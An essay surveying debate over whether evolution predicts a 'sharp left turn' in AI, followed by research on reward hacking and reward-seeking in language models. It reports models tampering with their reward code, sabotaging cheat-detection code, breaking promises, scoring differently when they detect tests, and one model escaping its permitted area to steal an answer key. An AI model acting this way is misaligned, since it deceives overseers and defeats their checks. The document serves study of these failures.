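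Soares doesn't mean an AI that rewrites its own code, although he thinks that could also happen. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

His forecast is hard to test in advance because he has already seen most of the early evidence he expects. He admits that people who doubt it now will therefore probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He also lists some objections to his use of human history but declines to argue with them. One is that human power came from the invention of culture, and that nothing already inside our culture could gain the same advantage over us. Quintin Pope devoted an essay to a version of this objection.

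### Culture and the speed of learning

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. Its members learn throughout their lives, and when they die, everything they have learned is lost. Only their genes remain, and selection changes the mix slightly. Humans, by contrast, teach some of what they know to the next generation, which can add to it.

How much difference this makes depends on how much faster a brain learns than a genome changes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each person's brain then makes

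2 × 630,000,000 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

in the time that selection takes to make one. If culture kept only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, that would still be about 120,000 updates for each genetic one. Pope rounds this down and says that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The figures are rough, and they count one brain update as equal to one step of selection, though Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. The conclusion can hold even if the errors are large. If culture kept one part in a million, it would still be over 1,000 times faster than genes. The two speeds would be equal only if culture kept about one part in a billion.

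That robustness is also a problem for Pope. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and they surely pick up more than a billionth of what their mothers know. By this arithmetic, chimpanzee culture should have overtaken chimpanzee genes long ago, yet chimpanzees' tools have hardly improved. Passing knowledge on can't be enough, so each generation must also improve on what it receives. The calculation omits this improvement, although Pope's description of culture includes it.

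### Does AI training have a hidden reserve?

Pope attributes the jump in human ability to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. Before culture, evolution had produced powerful learners, but what each animal learned was lost when it died. He argues that so much learning had been wasted this way that human ability rose suddenly once culture began to preserve it.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of tiny ones. They use small models to choose the settings for the large one. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

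Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like the same waste. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 11 percent, of the computation the newest one used. Recovering all of that computation would help only a little.

Researchers have also tried placing one learning process inside another, as brains learn within the larger process of natural selection. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner learning. Pope concludes that nobody would choose an inner-to-outer ratio of a billion to one. He says developers would have to do three things to repeat the human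 jump by the same mechanism: build an inner learner with no human values in its objective, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

Reasoning models have since made this less clear. One reader asked Pope whether a model that writes a very long chain of thought before receiving any reward comes close to his description. Even a chain of a million tokens is over 1,000 times shorter than his figure of 1.2 billion brain updates. Another reader pointed out that developers can make training respond to what the chain contains, whereas natural selection can't put what an animal saw into its offspring's genes.

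But AI also wastes what it learns, as the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit noted in a reply to Pope. If someone explains something new to a language model and then opens a new conversation, the explanation is gone. A good way to keep such lessons would give AI roughly the kind of untapped source of improvement that Pope says it lacks, though nobody knows how large the gain would be.

### The fast loops that Pope allows

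Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, and he describes two ways it might. AIs could do AI research, so that progress speeds up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or AIs could seek out their own training data. To get better at bioengineering, for example, an AI might run experiments and learn from the results in a cycle much faster than human science.

He expects both to be gentler than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learner many times faster than anything before it. He also expects narrower gains. People became good at many things by gathering knowledge in one field after another, and he thinks an AI would also need new data from each field. Developers can already experiment with early versions of both loops. Pope considers the data loop riskier, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its network's design.

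The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these loops look a lot like culture. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he compares AIs that do AI research to people working out how to train other people, and AIs that seek data to people preparing lessons for their children. He sees no reason why progress shouldn't become many times faster if an AI could do a researcher's job at machine speed, with many copies working at once. Agricultural civilization lasted for millennia, he notes, industrial civilization for centuries and the information age for decades. A rise to superintelligence within a few years would continue that pattern, and he would call it a sharp enough turn.

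Pope replied that a sharp left turn, as Soares defined it, requires both fast progress and the failure of existing safety methods as the AI's abilities spread. But fast progress alone would leave developers less time to check whether their methods still worked, so speed matters even if the rest of Soares's forecast is wrong.

### Dropping an example once its cause is known

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the jump in human ability, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop mentioning evolution when we forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. His example is an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions.

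Mowshowitz objects that the rule would throw out most or almost all arguments from past cases, since there is usually some known mechanism that doesn't carry over exactly. He also considers a history in which civilization developed slowly and steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. He thinks it would be crazy for that history to leave our expectations about AI unchanged, so what actually happened must count as evidence too.

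His logic is right. If the absence of a jump would make us less worried, its presence has to make us more worried. Pope's answer was that such a world is close to impossible, and he put the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Let G be the claim that something general about learning systems produces sudden jumps. Soares, as Pope reads him, thinks the human jump was almost certain if G is true and almost impossible if it is false. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because evolution's waste was enough to cause it. Bayes' rule gives the effect on G:

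P(G | jump) = P(jump | G) × P(G) / P(jump)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that G has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that G would make a jump certain.

| Chance of the human jump if G is false | Chance of G after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The bottom row is Pope's position, and there his rule is exactly right. The rule applies only when the known cause was sure to produce the result by itself. Few historical explanations are that certain, so the rule excludes fewer comparisons than Mowshowitz feared. Someone who is half sure that evolution's waste would have been enough is in the middle row, and for that person human history is modest evidence for a jump in AI.

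### How well does anyone understand the human jump?

Kulveit mainly objects that Pope has the biology wrong, or is at least far too confident about it. Animals pass a lot to their offspring without using genes, by teaching them, giving them useful microbes, affecting them through hormones before birth and leaving them things like beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes them to be a mechanism for learning by imitation. If there was so much to gain from passing on knowledge, and animals already had ways to do it, it is strange that none of them took the opportunity earlier.

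A reader replied that these channels are far weaker than speech. A dam changes the surroundings of young beavers but teaches them nothing about dams, and imitation copies an action without explaining why it works. This reply defends part of Pope's account, but it also makes language, and what language can express, more important than the fact that knowledge survived after the individual who held it died.

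Kulveit suggests that culture may have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas and habits spread from brain to brain. This process starts to grow rapidly when each person who has an idea passes it to more than one other person on average. Suppose 100 people know how to make a certain trap. If they and each new learner teach an average of 0.9 others, the number of new learners falls below one after 50 rounds. If the average is 1.1, it grows to nearly 12,000. So a slight improvement in teaching can have a huge effect, even if brains are improving smoothly.

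Other changes might have mattered as much, such as better cooperation and cooking with fire, which reduced the energy people spent on digestion. Modern people's talent for learning from one another is poor evidence about the original cause, because humans have had thousands of generations to adapt to life with culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but that doesn't mean a hidden store of tameness in wolves gave rise to chihuahuas.

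This weakens Pope's rule, which requires us to know what caused the human jump, but it doesn't show that AI will make a similar one. If the cause was a threshold like the one in the trap example, AI might have one too, for instance the point at which each improvement AIs make to AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

### The story of Ev

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he therefore replaces evolution with Ev, a demigod who designs people. Ev is intelligent but can't foresee everything. She wants people to be good at passing on their genes, so about 100,000 years ago she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a reward function in which injuries hurt and sugar tastes good. She tests her design in Africa, makes some adjustments, sees that it works, and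 then leaves until 2025.

Ev finds people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house. Some take a drug to reduce the hunger she gave them, and others take hormones to avoid having children. Although she designed all of their innate drives, she would have struggled to predict any of this. Byrnes compares Ev to the programmers of a future AGI, and her long absence to a period in which AIs work things out for themselves without people following in detail.

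While Ev was away, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without getting bigger brains or lessons from outside. Language models, by contrast, have improved because people keep giving them more layers, new data and better training methods. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change from that kind of progress to open-ended learning that AIs do on their own. He distinguishes it from AIs doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer children. In early 2025 he wrote that the turn had not yet begun. He expected it to be more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years.

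Byrnes also says that human progress is more than a single step from no science to some science. He is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked when she returned. This is less of a problem for Pope than it may seem, since culture would keep advancing at its higher speed. They disagree mainly about whether AIs already have what early humans gained.

### Generating ideas, selecting them and building on them

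According to Byrnes, this kind of progress requires a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones and a way to keep building on them. Scientists propose theories, discard those that fail and teach the rest to students, who build on them. He thinks Pope writes only about how people generate and pass on ideas. Language models do that very well, but a system that can't select the good ones will fill up with nonsense, as image search results did with misleading AI-generated pictures.

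Selection can rely on outside evidence. AlphaZero could keep improving at chess because the rules always determine who has won. In mathematics, the program Lean can check whether a formal proof is correct. But selection can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without a proof checker. People can also use discernment in economics or military strategy, where no program can check the answers.

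Pope agrees that to teach itself, a system must be better at judging its work than at producing it. It can then produce many answers, train on the ones it judges best and repeat the process. He expects this to stall in most fields because the system's scores will eventually stop matching real quality. Chess and formal proofs are exceptions. Byrnes thinks this underestimates discernment, which can improve with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

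He also calls it nonsense to measure how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new experiments. Some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and published papers often already contain the data they need, which nobody has analysed well. This is a good reason to expect an AI with excellent judgement to need fewer experiments than Pope suggests. It would still need some, and in biology it would have to wait for cells to grow.

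### If the designer stays to watch

Much of what goes wrong for Ev happens because she isn't there. If she had come back every 20 years, she could have made 5,000 inspections, and she might have noticed an early contraceptive and changed people's drives before its use spread. AI developers can read what a model writes, check samples of its work, study its internal activity and stop it. Byrnes thinks this supervision makes more difference than testing before release. Tests can't cover ideas the AI has not yet had, and an AI running a company would need to keep having new ones.

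*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) tries to recast the whole dispute as a question about "slack", meaning how far a learner can go before some outside process corrects it. Evolution left brains enormous slack because the only feedback was whether the animal reproduced, whereas a chatbot that receives a rating for every answer has very little. The post suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with rare feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation.

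A commenter doubted that measuring slack would end the argument. Finding a lot of slack might change minds on Pope's side, but finding little would not reassure Soares's side, because they doubt that people can and will step in when they need to.

Supervision also requires someone who understands what the learner is doing. If Ev had known only about stone tools, she could have watched a nuclear laboratory every day without realizing what it was for. Byrnes thinks people can follow AI's work today partly because they still do much of the selecting and building themselves. He expects that to end once AIs can do those jobs without people.

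### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes remarked in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. That remark is now out of date. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent.

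One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her as saying that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and is 17.4 million lines of Lean long.

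These proofs show that AI can generate important new ideas, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about selection, because Byrnes had already singled out mathematics as a field where a program can do the judging. Forty-two percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. But the model also seems to have judged well without such a proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn only three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, although mathematicians had barely begun to read them.

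There is less evidence that the model built on its own work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. That is impressive independence within each problem, but OpenAI posed the problems, and working on each for a few hours is different from spending years developing a theory and deciding what to ask next.

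Soares can point out that AI went from solving no famous conjectures to solving the Riemann hypothesis in under two years, and that nobody could have trained it on the answers. In this one field, progress has sped up about as sharply as he expected. But his forecast also requires the same leap in many fields at once and a collapse of safety methods, and the theorems are not evidence of either. Pope can reply that the leap came from people training new models in a field with unusually good feedback, not from a learner inside an old model suddenly starting to improve rapidly. Still, his argument gave little reason to expect progress this abrupt in any field.

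The proofs also show how supervision could fail even if the designer never leaves. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of them had yet been understood by any human. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described a new set of manuscripts as "raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. With Lean, people can trust a proof before they understand it, but they have no such program for a business plan or a proposed safety method.

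### Judgement without a proof checker

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the paper is readable. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases. This is one expert's first reaction to one paper, but it suggests that the model did better at the part of the work that a program can check. Byrnes had similarly heard, though he wasn't sure, that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 got better at new problems in science and mathematics but slightly worse at things like poetry. Those models had probably trained on problems with known answers.

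In early 2025, Byrnes thought language models lacked a way to make their judgements accumulate, as scientists do when they take a mistaken idea out of the textbooks and the next generation learns from the corrected version. He never claimed that the models have no discernment. The proofs of 2026 don't show that AIs can now accumulate judgements this way in economics or philosophy, and Byrnes expects the sharp left turn to bring such progress in every field. So far, the evidence also fits Pope's expectation that AI's gains will be uneven.

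Poor judgement would do the most harm when an AI repeatedly trains on the answers it judges best. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean would reject an invalid proof however highly the model rated it. In research without such a check, a model that overrated its weaker reports would train on them, and more rounds of training could make the model worse.

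## Do AI systems trained on reward come to seek it?

A model trained on a flawed score may learn to aim for the score itself. Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes tests. A program that passes by cheating gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to the pass. Language models have often learned to cheat this way, but it is harder to tell whether they also come to seek the reward itself.

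### Gaming a test and wanting the reward

People usually call such cheating "reward hacking", but they use the term for two different things. In specification gaming, a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend, such as writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. In reward optimization, the model tries to raise the reward itself, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens habits of thought and mostly doesn't become a goal. He later separated the two kinds of cheating in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, arguing that nearly all the cheating developers had seen was specification gaming and so didn't contradict his 2022 essay.

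It is sometimes unclear whether a model has tampered with its reward function or only with an input to it. One reader cited a model that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to read zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be, and that the model had left the function itself alone. A third doubted that the distinction matters much, because a model rarely gets the chance to overwrite the number that training uses. But the distinction affects what developers should do. If they expect a model to seek reward itself, they have more reason to protect the reward system and less reason to worry that the model has learned an unrelated goal.

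A model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it seeks reward either. Turner points out that a model that writes, before answering, that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the text it learned from. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. His 2022 essay argued against only the last of these possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

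### Game agents with the wrong goal

Some of the clearest early experiments used agents that had no concept of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

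The reward function was correct. The agents failed because moving right had always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin itself. They still collected the coin somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they did not ignore it completely. In the actor-critic system, the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had come to value a particular place.

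In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In a third experiment, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense, and the agents learned to seek keys for their own sake. When keys became plentiful, the agents often gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless.

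Langosco and colleagues also make the comparison with evolution, and their results support the evolution argument's weaker claim, that this kind of mismatch can happen. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately vary the training, and the experiments suggest that this helps. When only 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents did far better. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. An agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

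### Access to the reward code

Language models can understand what a reward function is, so researchers can test whether they will tamper with one. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by agreeing with a user's politics and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model the chance to edit the code that computed its own reward.

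The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those, it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A model that had not gone through the series never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the same rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

Turner gives a lower count, 8 in 33,000, and takes the result as support for his view. On either count, the model was very far from reliably choosing reward. But the comparison with the untrained model suggests that practice in milder forms of gaming made tampering more likely, even though nobody had trained it to tamper.

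### What a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published a larger study of this kind of spread, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. CyberScoop reported that its 21 researchers included people from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop its Claude models.

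According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, every measure of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. It also considered harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage it 12 percent of the time. Safety training based on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some other kinds of work.

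Changing the instructions the model saw during training prevented most of this. One version included the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that this would help developers find flaws in their tests. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reported that a strict ban increased the misbehaviour when training still rewarded cheating.

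The models took much the same actions and got much the same rewards in each case, but they learned different things. A model that cheats against instructions is rewarded just after defying the people in charge, while one that cheats with permission is rewarded just after doing what they asked. This fits Turner's account of credit assignment, and it means that a list of a model's rewarded actions is not enough to predict what the model will learn.

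Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Anthropic describes a related study in which a model trained on examples of cheating, paired with prompts that asked for it, did not learn to cheat in general. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts ranging from an outright request to cheat to a warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do it so blatantly.

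Teaching a model that cheating is acceptable seems to be less effective at preventing wider misalignment than directly asking it to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI, then on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. As the title suggests, the model may have learned the claim without relying on it when it acted.

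### Thinking about the grader

OpenAI has found a different change in models that hardly cheated. In a March 2026 post, it examined part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, one of its reasoning models, before any safety training. During this training, the model did more of what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might score or monitor a task, beyond what the task itself mentions. It also searched the computer more often for a program that might be doing the grading. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no tasks of that kind.

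OpenAI did not see the broad malice found in the November study, and the model rarely cheated successfully throughout training. So a model can begin to think about its grader without first being rewarded for much cheating, likely because guessing what a grader will reward helps with almost any task.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of the same model. The user asked for one kind of number, odd or even, while a note beside the request hinted that the other kind would get a higher reward. Copies of the model from later in training followed the hint more often. They also followed it when the note referred to a "score" or "grade", but not when it referred to a "cost". The latest copy sometimes followed the hint even when the instructions said that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it.

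Later training changed this behaviour unevenly. In a test that pressured the model to falsify safety records, its misaligned actions fell from 95.2 percent before safety training to 0.7 percent in the released version, and its metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test of whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid losing abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model did better on the safety records test because its motives improved or because it stopped writing such thoughts down.

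### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct method is to change a model's beliefs about what earns reward and watch what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with copies of o3 from four points in the same training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards.

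The method uses thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader might prefer single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders double ones, with the preferences reversed in a second set. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies ordinary programming tasks. Each set includes opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume everyone else shared it.

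If R₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a habit that is already nearly universal can't become much more common in percentage terms. To check the method, the researchers built one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified which model was which, though it was less reliable for the one built to please users.

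The researchers tested three questions of coding style with every pairing of four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. They trained 36 copies for each of the four points in the run. On average across 14 kinds of task, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

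In another test, on a more serious matter than punctuation, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

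On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late copy had broken its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the main change is the fall to 9 percent. It became honest when it had learned from the documents that honesty was rewarded, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leaders preferred finishing the task. Developers who tested such a model for honesty could get an excellent result that mainly showed the model could recognize what they were testing.

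Redwood Research supplied two other models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Learning to cheat had made both more sensitive to the grader. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something more general.

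The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work.

While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the representation affected the model's behaviour, though it doesn't show why the model behaved as it did.

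### A model that learned to cheat on a large scale

Anthropic researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They started from an early version of a model in Anthropic's large Opus class and called the result Hacker-Opus. They think this training run plausibly resembles one by a developer that had not worked hard to prevent cheating.

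In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its permitted area and attacked other organizations' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack, so the training was very probably the cause.

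Where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared well aligned. The researchers found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the task at hand. Such a model is less frightening than one with secret long-term plans, but its misalignment is hard to notice. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release tests also failed to detect the severe misalignment behind some real cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour.

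Some people doubt that such models are pursuing a goal at all. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* says that Claude Opus can agree with an observation and still almost never act on it, even when a model that wanted to satisfy its user or a judge would have to. It says this looks more like "an overpowering urge". One of the researchers behind the document experiments replied that their results count against this explanation, because a fixed urge to write code in a certain way would not reverse when a model learned that its grader preferred the opposite. That answer is convincing for o3, but Opus might work differently.

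### Turner's revised view and his prediction

Turner now thinks models are more likely to seek reward than he thought in 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it started early in training, and that a system couldn't seek reward that early because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to love their friends before they hear about dopamine. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner says he hadn't understood this well enough.

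The same fact weakens Quintin Pope's argument about missing concepts. By the time developers begin to reward a language model, it may already have concepts of honesty and kindness, but it also has a concept of graders.

Turner gives two further reasons for his change of mind. Models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and may come to behave like those AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

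He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, a published experiment must give a trained system a clear choice between getting more reward while leaving the task undone and finishing the task for no extra reward. The system must choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. A second prediction concerns whether reinforcement learning alone would produce such behaviour, without the influence of training text about badly behaved AIs.

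None of these experiments clearly meets the conditions, so they do not settle the first prediction. The late copy of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time, but it did so to finish the task and did not tamper with the reward signal. Hacker-Opus comes closer because it was willing to tamper with its reward, but that is a weaker result than choosing reward over a finished task seven times in ten. A model could also do a great deal of harm for the sake of a score without meeting Turner's strict conditions.

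### Several motives, one reward

Mallen and Shlegeris explain in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) that training strengthens any pattern of thought that leads a model to behave in rewarded ways, whatever the pattern is aimed at. This makes it hard to infer a model's motive from its success in training.

Suppose a coding model faces 100 tests, five of which are wrong. A model whose only goal is to write correct code passes 95. A reward-seeker passes all 100 by returning the wrong answers that the faulty tests require. A schemer, whose goal is long-term power, does the same because it knows that developers are more likely to release a model with a high score. A model with no general goal can also pass all 100 if it has picked up the habits of writing correct code and matching any expected answer it can see. The last three models score the same, so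 training doesn't distinguish between them, and it favours each of them over the model the developers wanted.

After release, the schemer would look for chances to gain power. The reward-seeker might go on doing whatever seemed likely to earn reward, and the model with two habits might go on coding much as before. One way to tell the schemer from the reward-seeker is to make a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker should accept, while the schemer should refuse, to avoid detection.

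The odd-and-even test of o3 is a little like such an offer, and readers disagreed about what it showed. One reader thought that only a model interested in immediate reward would reveal itself so carelessly. A researcher who worked on the test replied that o3's reasoning was too muddled to support that conclusion. The model often persuaded itself that the developers really wanted it to follow the hint, or that nobody would check. It might also have correctly judged that being caught would have few consequences for it.

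Reward alone doesn't determine which of these motives a model learns, so other factors must. Simple motives may be easier for a network to learn, and habits may be quicker to use. There are also many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might favour schemers. Current models remain close to what they learned from human text, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would earn more reward.

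Varied training could have opposite effects on different systems. Moving the coin around during training helped the CoinRun agents learn the intended goal. But when a model trains on thousands of kinds of task, few habits work in all of them, while trying to get a high score from the grader works in nearly all of them. Variety could therefore favour reward-seeking unless the graders reward only what developers want.

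Mallen said in a May 2026 clarification that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on what it wants, which may turn out to be the main influence on its motives. He also expects motives to keep changing after release, once AIs have better memories and can pass ideas to one another. Much of what people want comes from their culture, and selection among their distant ancestors can't explain it.

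### Expectations and results

Steven Byrnes's forecast of a callous AI is the hardest to compare with these experiments. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says he means systems that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | What it led people to expect | What researchers have seen in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Systems will skilfully pursue things that merely went along with their score | Game agents did so, but more varied training largely corrected them |
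| Training as a human lifetime | Reward will strengthen the thoughts that led to it, and systems will mostly not want reward itself | Permission to cheat changed what models learned from cheating, and tampering was rare in 2024. But o3 became more sensitive to its grader as training went on |
| Rats that stimulated their own brains | A learner that has had direct access to its reward may seek it at great cost | Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its reward and do harm for a high score, but behaved well where it saw no grader |
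| A brain without social instincts | An AI whose reward function includes no concern for people will be ruthless | No direct test yet, because language models learn so much from human text before they receive any reward |

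## How language models differ from brains

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human text before developers give them any reward. No animal starts life that way, and natural selection does not work from examples. Brains and evolution may therefore be poor guides to today's AI, even if they are good guides to some future kind of AI.

### Behaviour copied from text

When a model is pretrained on a document in which the next word is "thanks", it becomes more likely to write "thanks" in that context. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that brains do nothing like it. A child who watches someone ride a bicycle learns what riding looks like, but she can't see the commands she has to send to her own muscles to ride.

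Byrnes thinks people imitate one another because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. They are also selective about it. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A base model continues text without needing any such motive. Its only output is a probability for each possible next token, which serves as both a prediction and a choice of what to write. People can predict something without wanting it, such as rain.

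Byrnes uses this difference to explain why today's models mostly seem nice. When someone in a document helps a stranger, the help is usually sincere, so a model that copies such text mostly copies sincere help. He finds it implausible that language models are friendly as part of a scheme, especially models built before developers began heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

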